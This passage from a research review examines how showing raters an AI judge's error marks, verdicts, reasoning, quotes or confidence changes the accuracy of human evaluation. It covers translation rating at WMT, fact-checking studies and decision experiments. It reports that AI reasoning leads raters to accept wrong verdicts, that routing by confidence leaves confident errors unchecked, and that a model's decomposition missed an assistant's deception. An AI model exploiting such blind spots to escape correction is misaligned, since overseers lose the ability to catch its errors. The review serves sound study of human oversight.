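The researchers also garbled parts of some translations, so that one sentence ended "the meeting squirrels are never", and left the garbled words unmarked. Raters with AI marks highlighted the garbled words 71% of the time, and raters without them 56% of the time. But raters with AI marks scored the garbled version lower than the intact one only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for raters without them. Raters became more critical of GEMBA's marks after such a passage, accepting 84% of them in the document just before it and 73% in the one just after.

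The raters were clearly reading the text, but squirrels in a sentence about a meeting are much easier to spot than a slightly wrong legal term. Beck and colleagues found a similar gap between typing mistakes and errors that take knowledge to recognize. The garbled passages also tested only whether raters noticed missing marks, so they would not have revealed whether a rater accepted a false mark on a good phrase.

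Some marks may be false, since raters who saw AI marks ended up with more than three times as many errors as those who didn't. Either raters without help overlook most errors, or raters with help accept objections they would never have raised. The first explanation has some support from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), in which raters using a new procedure found nearly all the errors marked in an earlier WMT annotation, while that annotation covered only 21% of the errors they found. But in the same comparison, two automatic detectors, one of them a version of GEMBA, covered only 36% to 49% of the errors that people had marked using ESA. Raters who search only near the highlights would therefore miss many errors.

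People also disagree about what counts as an error. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the F1 score between two rounds of human error marks was at most 0.51. A rater who sees a doubtful phrase already highlighted can easily find a reason to keep the mark.

Zouhar and colleagues warn against using assisted ratings to evaluate automatic metrics, because the ratings are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks. They also found that GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the assisted raters both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Using a different model to mark errors might reduce the risk of favouring a system built on the same model.

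Leaving out the segments in which GEMBA found no errors would have saved more work than showing raters its marks did. These made up 24% of segments, and when the researchers gave them all a perfect score instead of using the human ratings, only one pair of translation systems changed places in the ranking. Raters could have skipped these segments and rated the rest without seeing GEMBA's marks.

### What WMT does

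WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's best-known annual comparison of translation systems. When Fomicheva and Specia wrote, its raters commonly used a reference translation. By 2025 they worked from the original, which could be a text, a screenshot or a video. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that raters used ESA for most language pairs and marked the errors themselves. For two pairs they used an older, more detailed procedure that also records each error's type.

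The human reference translations were ranked alongside the systems' translations and were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. For English to Chinese, ten systems had higher average scores than the human translation. Raters who had to treat that translation as the standard might have marked several of these systems down for improving on it. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also partly reflect the raters' taste in style.

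The 2025 results also suggest a reason not to show raters an AI judge's marks. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs, but human raters placed it considerably lower. Its developers had trained it with scores from GEMBA and another automatic metric, and the automatic ranking used versions of both. If the raters had started from GEMBA's marks, their ratings might have reflected some of GEMBA's bias toward a system trained on its scores.

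When raters saw no pre-marked errors, the correlation between them ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for those into Egyptian Arabic, and it was below 0.3 for Chinese and Japanese. Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted this correlation.

WMT (2026) announced a switch to contrastive evaluation for 2026, with raters seeing three systems' translations of the same text side by side. Raters still mark the errors themselves and score each translation separately. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a release of 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. WMT also uses these marks as the gold standard for testing automatic evaluators, which would be circular if an automatic evaluator had supplied them.

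In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure on translations from English into Japanese. When raters saw three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, a saving of about 31%, compared with 10% from GEMBA's marks. The average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. Raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, and gave every system a higher average score, so they may have saved some of the time by searching less thoroughly.

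The neighboring translations serve as a kind of reference, though nobody presents them as correct. An output lost only about half a point out of 100 when a stronger one appeared beside it, and WMT can spread this effect evenly by choosing the neighbors at random. But a mistake that all three systems share may be harder to notice, because the original is the only text on the screen that contradicts it.

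### A standard to compare with

A reference answer describes what a good output would contain and leaves the rater to judge the actual output. A tired rater who sees the verdict "inaccurate" can adopt it without reading the output, but has to read both texts to compare an output with a reference answer. Two raters who share a reference answer can also still notice different faults. Ratings therefore depend more on the rater's own judgment with a reference answer than with a verdict. Pre-marked errors fall between the two, because each mark judges a few words while the rater still decides the overall score.

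However, a mistake in a reference answer affects more ratings than a mistaken verdict does. An AI judge that wrongly passes the Suez sentence misleads the people who rate that sentence, while a reference answer that says the canal was shut for five years misleads everyone who rates any chatbot's answer to the question. Chatbots that correctly say eight years then lose points.

Even a flawless reference answer can lead raters to mark down good outputs that differ from it. The risk is small for a question with only one right answer, such as how long the canal was closed, and much greater for a summary or advice. Automatic metrics have the same problem, and *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that paraphrased references reduce it.

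A project can divide several references among its human raters. In Fomicheva and Specia's experiment, using a single reference would have produced an average score between 1.98 and 2.74, depending on the reference. Giving each of the four references to a quarter of the raters would have produced 2.41. The raters would have agreed slightly less, but each reference's peculiarities would have had only a quarter of the effect on the average.

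## Showing the verdict, the reasoning or only the evidence

An AI judge that checks facts produces search results, quotes and reasoning as well as a verdict. A project can show raters all of this, or show only the search results and quotes and let raters reach their own verdict. Jain and colleagues measured how much difference this choice makes.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Bard gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking had labeled each sentence, and the majority label served as ground truth. The AI judge was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It had been trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotes, explain what they imply for each claim and give a verdict.

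The judge was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Unassisted raters, 475 people recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received five or six of their ratings, and the majority rating was right 80.6% of the time. A team that had to choose between the judge and these raters would therefore choose the judge.

People could still help where the judge was less confident, as measured by how consistent its verdicts were over 50 runs. Jain and colleagues accepted the judge's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On these, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts gave a net gain of about 30 correct sentences and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

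This kind of routing misses errors that the judge makes confidently. The judge was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and only 111 of them were among the 280 sent to raters. No rater saw the other 125, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes routing look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

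### Ten displays

In the next experiment, ten separate groups of about 72 people each rated the uncertain sentences. One group had no help. Another saw the judge's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotes the judge had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the judge's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full arguments from the AI, one for the sentence being accurate and one for it being inaccurate. The instructions warned everyone who had help that the AI could be wrong.

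The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 sentences under five of the displays.

| Shown to raters | All sentences | Judge's verdict right | Judge's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
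| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the judge's accuracy.)

Showing only the evidence helped when the judge was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which no other display achieved. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped even more when the judge was right, but led to severe over-reliance when it was wrong. Also adding the confidence score made little difference. Accuracy was 84% when the judge was right, and there was significant over-reliance when it was wrong.

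The verdict alone does not seem to cause all of this harm. Raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse when it was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. The drop became significant when the verdict came with a confidence score, and much larger when it came with reasoning. When raters see only the word "accurate", their only reason to believe it is trust in the judge. A fluent explanation gives them further reasons, and they have to find the flaw in those.

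The opposed arguments may have failed for practical reasons. They were twice as long as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. Raters may also have ignored them.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. The over-reliance on verdicts with reasoning has a p-value below 0.001. The accuracy gain from quotes has a p-value of 0.023, which isn't very convincing when nine displays were each compared with the unassisted group. Raters who saw quotes were also not significantly more accurate than most of the groups that saw reasoning or verdicts.

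Whether to show the verdict should depend on how often the judge is right. If the rates in the table held for other pools, raters would be more accurate with the full argument and its verdict than with evidence alone once the judge was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the judge alone would be more accurate than individual raters with either display, so showing the verdict would give the most accurate result only in the narrow range between the two. The percentages would change with the difficulty of the sentences, but Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern at higher confidence, where some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone and the judge alone did better still.

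Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict over-relied on them even when they were paid for accuracy. Beck and colleagues had offered a small bonus that few could win, but here anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences that the judge got wrong. Every display made raters slower, and the search results alone slowed them most.

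### What changes with practice

To combine evidence with routing, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotes. These raters' majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted raters.

This comparison overstates how much the evidence helped. The unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, when the task was new, while the assisted ones came from a pool that included people who had already taken part. Part of the two-point gain may therefore come from practice.

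A later wave of experiments supports this suspicion. By then, unassisted raters were right about 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the uncertain sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and showing them evidence raised it negligibly, to 90.5%. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now significantly lowered individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, from 74.1% without help to 70.0%.

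The likely explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the judge's quotes added little, while a wrong verdict could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. People who found the task hard may also have dropped out, which would raise the average without anyone improving. Either way, a project that picks a display in a pilot with newcomers should test it again a few months later.

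The full display reduced what the practised raters could contribute, but did not eliminate it. They were still more accurate than the judge on the uncertain sentences, at 70.0% compared with 60.5%. Routing those sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 87.7% when the judge was used for everything.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Jain and colleagues classify a sentence by whether the judge's final verdict was right, and they point out that the evidence may be sound even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge finds that the Suez Canal reopened in 1975, miscounts, and marks as correct the sentence that says it was closed for five years. This counts as a case where the AI was wrong, but a rater who sees only the quote has the information needed to judge the sentence correctly. The 64.0% in the table therefore doesn't show that raters can resist misleading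 evidence. Testing that would require labeling each quote as sound or misleading and comparing raters' accuracy on the two kinds.

The ground-truth labels also come from people. Jain and colleagues checked some of them and found them very accurate, but the 280 sentences are the ones that were hardest for the judge, and they may have been hard for the labelers too. The gain from evidence amounts to about 17 of these sentences. A few wrong labels would not matter much if they affected all displays equally, but they would matter more if the judge's searches turned up the same mistaken web pages that had misled the labelers, because raters would then be marked correct for repeating the error.

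Finally, the analysis scores every rating as right or wrong. It counts ratings of "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", and "can't confidently assess" as an error, so a rater who admits not knowing scores the same as one who is confidently mistaken. A developer who can pass doubtful sentences to a specialist would much prefer the first rater, but the results do not show which display makes raters more likely to admit when they don't know.

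### Explanations when the sources are at hand

Other experiments vary the explanation but let people consult the source material. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI system's answers were true. Some had only the source document, and others also saw either passages retrieved from it or an explanation by a language model. Both aids made checking faster without reducing accuracy. But compared with people who had only the document, those who saw explanations accepted the AI's answers more often, and those who saw passages accepted them less often. This fits the DeepMind result, since passages gave people something to check the answer against, while explanations gave them reasons to accept it.

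Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found less difference in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. An AI system gave a verdict and a certainty for each claim, and half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a control group saw neither.

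Participants accepted 39% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when they saw no explanation. These differences could be due to chance. But the explanations did make participants less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one.

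With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also can't show whether hiding the verdict would have helped, because everyone saw one. But it suggests that explanations do less damage when the documents are one click away and people open them. A rater who has already judged hundreds of sentences that day may well stop opening them and read only the explanation.

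Evidence alone can also mislead people. In a study by Warren and colleagues that hid the names of the sources, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An AI judge could mislead such people by quoting a precise but false figure, even without giving a verdict.

A judge's errors on true items can also cancel out the benefit of catching most false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the true ones, called 4 false and was unsure about the other 13. People who saw its assessments were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw none. Their belief in the true headlines that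 ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 percentage points. Fact checks written by people did help, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

### Checking one step at a time

If raters accept a wrong verdict because they don't examine the argument for it, a project could make them work through it themselves. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 online participants and ten claims, each made up of three smaller facts. One claim was that a trade agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that all World Trade Organization members are parties to it. The AI system, built on GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, was right about seven of the ten claims.

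All participants read Wikipedia documents and gave a first answer before they saw the AI's verdict. The control group judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the verdict. The second group did the same but also saw the AI's answer on each of the three facts along with the verdict. The third group judged each fact separately before seeing the AI's answers and verdict. The fourth group did the same as the third and also had to mark how useful each document was. The table gives the average accuracy of the final answers.

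| Procedure | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, then verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Whole claim, then verdict and AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Each fact, then verdict and AI's steps | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Each fact, with documents marked | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Showing the AI's steps increased over-reliance, much as showing the reasoning did in the DeepMind study. Having people judge the facts themselves first removed this effect, but it only raised accuracy on the three wrong verdicts to the control group's level. It also made people reject more correct verdicts. Marking the documents, which was supposed to make people more careful, raised their mental load and lowered accuracy further. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have been right 70% of the time, about as often as the best group.

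Working in steps can produce under-reliance on the AI, as it did with a claim about a Wampanoag chief's war service. The AI correctly said the claim was true, but the documents neither confirmed nor refuted one of its three facts. In the control group, 80% gave the right final answer, compared with 50% of those who had checked each fact separately. People who fail to confirm one part of a claim may become suspicious of the whole, although a missing document is weak evidence that the claim is false.

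Only three verdicts were wrong, so the results for over-reliance depend heavily on those particular claims. Checking the facts separately helped with two of them and hurt with the third. Participants who judged the individual facts more accurately also did better overall (70% vs. 58%). He and colleagues take this as support for stepwise checking when people do it well, but people who are good at judging small facts are probably good at judging whole claims too.

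The steps also have to be the right ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into an average of nine subtasks and asked people about those it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required a web search, though both figures come from small samples. It did not rise on questions about deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice, so nobody was asked to look for deception. If an AI judge chooses the steps, both it and the rater can miss a fault that falls outside them.

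### Tests with newer models

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. People were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, so the two answers did little to help people catch its mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people did no worse than they would have alone, so it does not meet the stricter definition.

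Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a clearer loss in a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including reports that might be deceptive and household tasks that a robot should refuse. Three raters voted on each item. Without help, their votes were right 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time, often on different items.

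Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude in random order, each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, most of which the model had already filled in. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the candidates and 64.5% with the subtasks. But raters corrected far fewer of the models' errors:

| Help | Right when the model was wrong, without help | With help |
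|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks (Gemini 3 Flash) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

For Claude, the number of corrected errors fell from about 500 to about 280. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this drop, because raters also agreed more often with correct answers.

These raters did not know which candidate answer Claude ranked first, but still rarely chose a correct alternative when its first choice was wrong. Among those who picked a listed answer in such cases, 11% chose the right one on questions about deceptive reports, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. The rationale for the wrong answer was apparently more convincing than the rationale for the right one.

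In one case, raters compared two nearly identical replies to a user who had asked whether music could have harmful effects on hormones. One reply ended with a question about a movie the user had seen. Both models treated the question as a mistake because the text they were given didn't mention a movie. The earlier part of the conversation, which neither the models nor the raters had, may have mentioned it. The user had preferred the reply with the movie question, as did all three unassisted raters, but all six raters who saw the AI's reasoning chose the other reply.

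These comparisons are less reliable than a randomized experiment because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters to them at random. On some factual questions, the assistants also lacked web search, while the versions of the models used as the standard of comparison had it. Raters may have done worse on those questions partly because the advice was worse. Seeing candidate answers lowered their accuracy on the search questions by 26 points.

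The routing that worked in the DeepMind study has not worked as well in other studies either. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3% when Xu and colleagues sent uncertain questions to people. In Shi and colleagues' tests, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using only people or only AI, whichever was better. Yet someone who always knew whether to trust Claude or the raters would have been right 78.0% of the time. The raters could have corrected some of the models' errors, but the models' confidence did not reliably indicate when to use the raters' answers.

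Neither study tested quotes without an argument, the display that worked best with new raters at Google DeepMind. Shi and colleagues name this display as a promising starting point for further work, along with asking raters for their own judgment before they see any advice. Both studies also used people recruited online instead of specialists. The closest evidence on skilled raters still comes from the later DeepMind wave, where evidence made no difference and the full display did harm. A specialist who already knows where to look would probably gain even less from an AI judge's quotes, unless the judge has found a source the specialist would have missed.

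## Showing the AI's confidence

At Google DeepMind, adding the judge's confidence to its reasoning and verdict made little difference, but raters saw only sentences the judge was fairly unsure about. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested the whole range of confidence without showing a verdict or an explanation. Participants saw a statement and the AI's probability that it was true, such as 80%. The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates how a newer AI model would change the results.

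### Accuracy at each level of confidence

Let x be the probability a calibrated AI system gives that a statement is true, so 80% of statements with x = 0.8 are true. Let V(x) be the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. V reflects everything that affects the person's answer, including what they look up, how hard they try and how badly they weigh x, so a designer who has measured V doesn't need a theory of any of these.

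At x = 0.5 the AI system alone can do no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time, partly because they could search the web. At x = 0.81, answering "true" every time would be right 81% of the time, while people were right about 79% of the time. At x = 0.24, answering "false" every time would be right 76% of the time, and people managed about 73%. The AI system alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of x and 1 − x. It should therefore decide alone wherever

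V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

In the experiment, this was the case below 0.33 and above 0.69. An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI system, because anyone who sees the AI's confidence can do at least as well by following it.

We can also use V to decide whether to show people the exact number or a vaguer one. Suppose half the statements in a pool have x = 0.24 and half have x = 0.81. People who see these numbers are right about 76% of the time on average. If the screen shows the average, 0.525, for every statement, they are right only about 63% of the time. Accuracy falls by 13 points because V is much lower in the middle than at either end. V is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never runs below the curve. If V is convex, replacing exact numbers with their average never raises accuracy, so people should see the exact number for every statement they decide.

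V doesn't have to be convex. If people stopped checking whenever they saw a number near 100%, a less precise number could make them more accurate. The measured curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

This method assumes that accuracy depends only on x. An "80%" must have the same effect whether the AI system gave every statement exactly 80% or gave half of them 70% and half 90%. This assumption is strong, but it lets a designer predict the results of untested policies.

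V also describes one person's answer. A developer who takes the majority vote of five raters needs to know how accurate the majority is at each x. V alone doesn't determine this, because showing all five raters the same number can make their errors more alike.

### Five policies

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia, in which 65.4% were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true without using the internet, and the researchers calibrated its estimates. Participants could click a link to a Google search. They entered their own probability and then saw the correct answer. Each correct classification earned them 35 cents, and greater accuracy also improved their chance of winning $20.

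The researchers estimated V from these answers and used it to predict how accurate decisions would be under other policies. In September 2024, they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Information about each statement people judged | Who decided when the AI was confident | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
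| Only the share of true statements in the database | People | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Exact probability | People | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| One of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | People | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Exact probability | AI | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Only the average probability of the remaining statements, 57% | AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. (The 73.5% in the table is the accuracy from the first stage, in which everyone saw the exact probability.)

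People without AI information were only slightly more accurate than someone who answered "true" every time. Seeing the probability helped, but people still did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. The best results came from using GPT-4o's answers when it was confident and leaving the other statements to people.

It then hardly mattered whether people saw the exact probabilities of the statements left to them. The difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance, which makes sense because a probability between 33% and 69% contains little information. People in a rating project can therefore rate the uncertain items blind and lose almost no accuracy. As with the routing at DeepMind, though, nobody checks the items on which the AI system is confidently wrong. A project that uses human ratings to measure an AI judge can't let that judge decide any of those ratings.

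Showing GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true helped most when that probability was low. When it was below 40%, people who didn't see it were right 61% of the time, and those who saw the level "24%" were right 73% of the time. When it was above 68%, accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. Most statements in the database were true, so a warning that one was probably false was more of a surprise.

The clearest error in the predictions was for people without AI information, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also slightly easier for people. Accuracy therefore depended slightly on which statements a number was based on, contrary to the assumption.

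Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also calculated how accurate a formula would be if it combined each person's answer with GPT-4o's probability. It would be 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% they had already reached, so they see little benefit in collecting people's answers and combining them afterwards. But the formula used only one person's answer at a time, and that person had already seen the probability. The result therefore does not show how much a project could gain by combining several blind ratings with the AI's probability, as in the 16-rater example.

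### The same calculation with a newer model

Because V describes people, the researchers could replace GPT-4o's probabilities with another model's without running a new experiment. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and let it search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
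| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving some statements to people adds almost nothing to accuracy. Most of the statements that people would still decide have probabilities close to 33% or 69%, where people are barely more accurate than the model. Showing people the probability and letting them decide everything would now lower accuracy by more than three points compared with using the model alone.

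Even the small remaining benefit may be overestimated. The 2024 participants could search the web but GPT-4o could not, so they often had information it lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol can find the same pages they can.

However, the database is no longer a good test of what people could add. The researchers examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the supposedly correct label, and the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that rate is typical, the model was actually wrong on only about 5% of the statements. Measuring whether people can catch such rare errors would require much more reliable labels.

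### Why people did not follow the number

One possible reason is that people made less effort when they saw the AI's probability. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability was 100% than when it was 50%. But the average drop across all statements was small. People who saw the exact probability spent 45 seconds per statement instead of 48, and clicked the search link for 37% of statements instead of 42%.

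The researchers estimated how often people would have been right if they had relied only on what they knew or found out themselves. Seeing the probability lowered this figure by 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 percentage points for statements that GPT-4o rated below 25%. Reduced effort could be a bigger problem elsewhere. The paper cites an experiment in which recruiters put in almost 40% less effort when their AI system was more accurate.

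Participants were overconfident in their own judgments. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. According to the researchers' model, removing people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points.

If people give the AI too little weight relative to their own information, a designer might be tempted to exaggerate its confidence, for example by showing 100% whenever the real probability is at least 75%. The researchers calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% as long as people took the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest numbers, because the exaggerated numbers give people less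 information.

### Radiologists made a different mistake

In their earlier radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's probabilities for various conditions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The combined judgment of five experienced specialists served as ground truth.

The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. They improved when the system was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI system did not have, did help.

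The radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight. They also double counted evidence from the X-ray that the AI had already used, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to this second mistake.

The fact-checkers had less opportunity to count evidence twice, because their assessments without AI information correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's, at 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones.

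A calculation with odds shows how differently the two groups weighed the evidence. Suppose that half of all claims are true, that a person's own evidence favors "false" by 3 to 1, and that an AI system's independent assessment favors "true" by 4 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 3 in favor of "true", or 57%. Both groups would put the probability much lower:

| | Counts the AI's 4 to 1 as | Counts their own 3 to 1 as | Resulting probability of "true" |
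|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 57% |
| Fact-checkers | 3.0 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 34% |
| Radiologists | 1.4 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 36% |

(The odds in the last two rows come from raising the original odds to the power of the weights estimated in the two experiments: 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence among fact-checkers, and 0.26 and 0.87 among radiologists.)

The two groups reach nearly the same wrong answer, but the fact-checkers do so mainly because they trust themselves too much, and the radiologists because they trust the AI too little. These mistakes can't be told apart from the final answers alone, and a remedy for one group might do little for the other. Proof that the AI system is accurate could help the radiologists, while the fact-checkers would need to learn how often they are wrong. Even that may not be enough, since the fact-checkers saw the correct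 answer after every statement and were still overconfident.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the task, the AI system and the information people could look up. The estimates for the fact-checkers assume that everyone combined the evidence in the same way, and this part of the analysis was not preregistered.

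The radiology study has a different explanation but leads to similar practical advice, which is to send most cases either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its probabilities.

### Replacing the number with a yes or no

When the law or an employer requires a person to decide, a simpler signal can work better than a probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 loan specialists to approve or reject real loan applications whose outcomes were known. An AI system estimated the probability that each applicant would repay on time. Each specialist judged ten applications with no AI information, ten with the exact probability, and ten for each of three thresholds (30%, 50% and 70%), seeing only whether the probability was above the threshold.

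| Shown to loan specialists | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI information | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Only the 50% threshold helped. The specialists also decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact probability. Many liked less information, as only 69 of the 149 chose the exact probability when they could pick their form of help.

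People can decide better when they see less detail about the AI's confidence, because grouping weak recommendations with strong ones makes the weak ones harder to overrule. Suppose the AI system gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, or odds of 3 to 2, but a specialist dislikes the applicant's low income. The system already took income into account, so approving is still right. If the specialist treats the income as new evidence and halves the odds, they drop to 3 to 4, or 43%, and the specialist rejects the applicant. Suppose instead that the screen shows only "above 50%", and that applicants in this group repay 80% of the time. Halving odds of 4 to 1 leaves 2 to 1, or 67%, and the specialist approves.

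This is an advantage only if people should not overrule the AI system. The specialists saw a few facts about each applicant, all of which the AI system also had. Their impressions added nothing to its probability, and the system alone would have been right 82% of the time. The fact-checkers did have information that GPT-4o lacked, so they needed to know when its confidence was low. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky find that a two-way signal would also be best in their experiment if the aim were agreement with the AI instead of accuracy.

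An overseer who is supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes should therefore be wary of such signals, because a display that makes weak recommendations harder to overrule does the same for wrong ones. Theory suggests further limits, as *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that simplifying information is least able to correct biased reasoning in the decisions where the information would be most valuable to an ideal reasoner.

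The fact-checkers did as well with three levels of confidence as with exact probabilities. Unlike a yes or no, three levels can separate "unsure" from "probably false" and "probably true". The researchers showed the levels as percentages, so the result may not carry over to labels such as red, yellow and green.

### Effects on people's own confidence

Raters often say how sure they are, and projects can use this to weight their ratings or to send doubtful items to a specialist. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the confidence an AI system displayed. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and it made most people's confidence a poorer guide to how often they were right.

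This can happen even if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, because it describes the AI's chance of being right, not the rater's. Suppose three raters would each be 60% sure of a rating on their own, but each reports 85% after seeing that the AI judge is 95% sure. A project that sends items to a specialist when raters are unsure would no longer send this one. If the project also averages the raters' confidence with the judge's, it counts the judge's confidence twice.

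Jain and colleagues asked their raters how confident they were in each rating but did not analyze the answers, so their published results do not show whether raters misled by the judge also felt more certain. Because the effect persists, people who have just worked with an AI judge may state too much or too little confidence even when its verdicts are hidden. A project that needs raters' own confidence should therefore collect it before showing them any verdicts.

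### Too little or too much trust

The fact-checkers would have done better on many statements if they had followed GPT-4o, while wrong verdicts misled the DeepMind raters. The same people can make both errors, because the two studies define them differently. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky say that people under-respond if, at a given probability, they are right less often than the AI system alone. Jain and colleagues say that raters over-rely if the AI's help makes them less accurate on the items that the AI got wrong.

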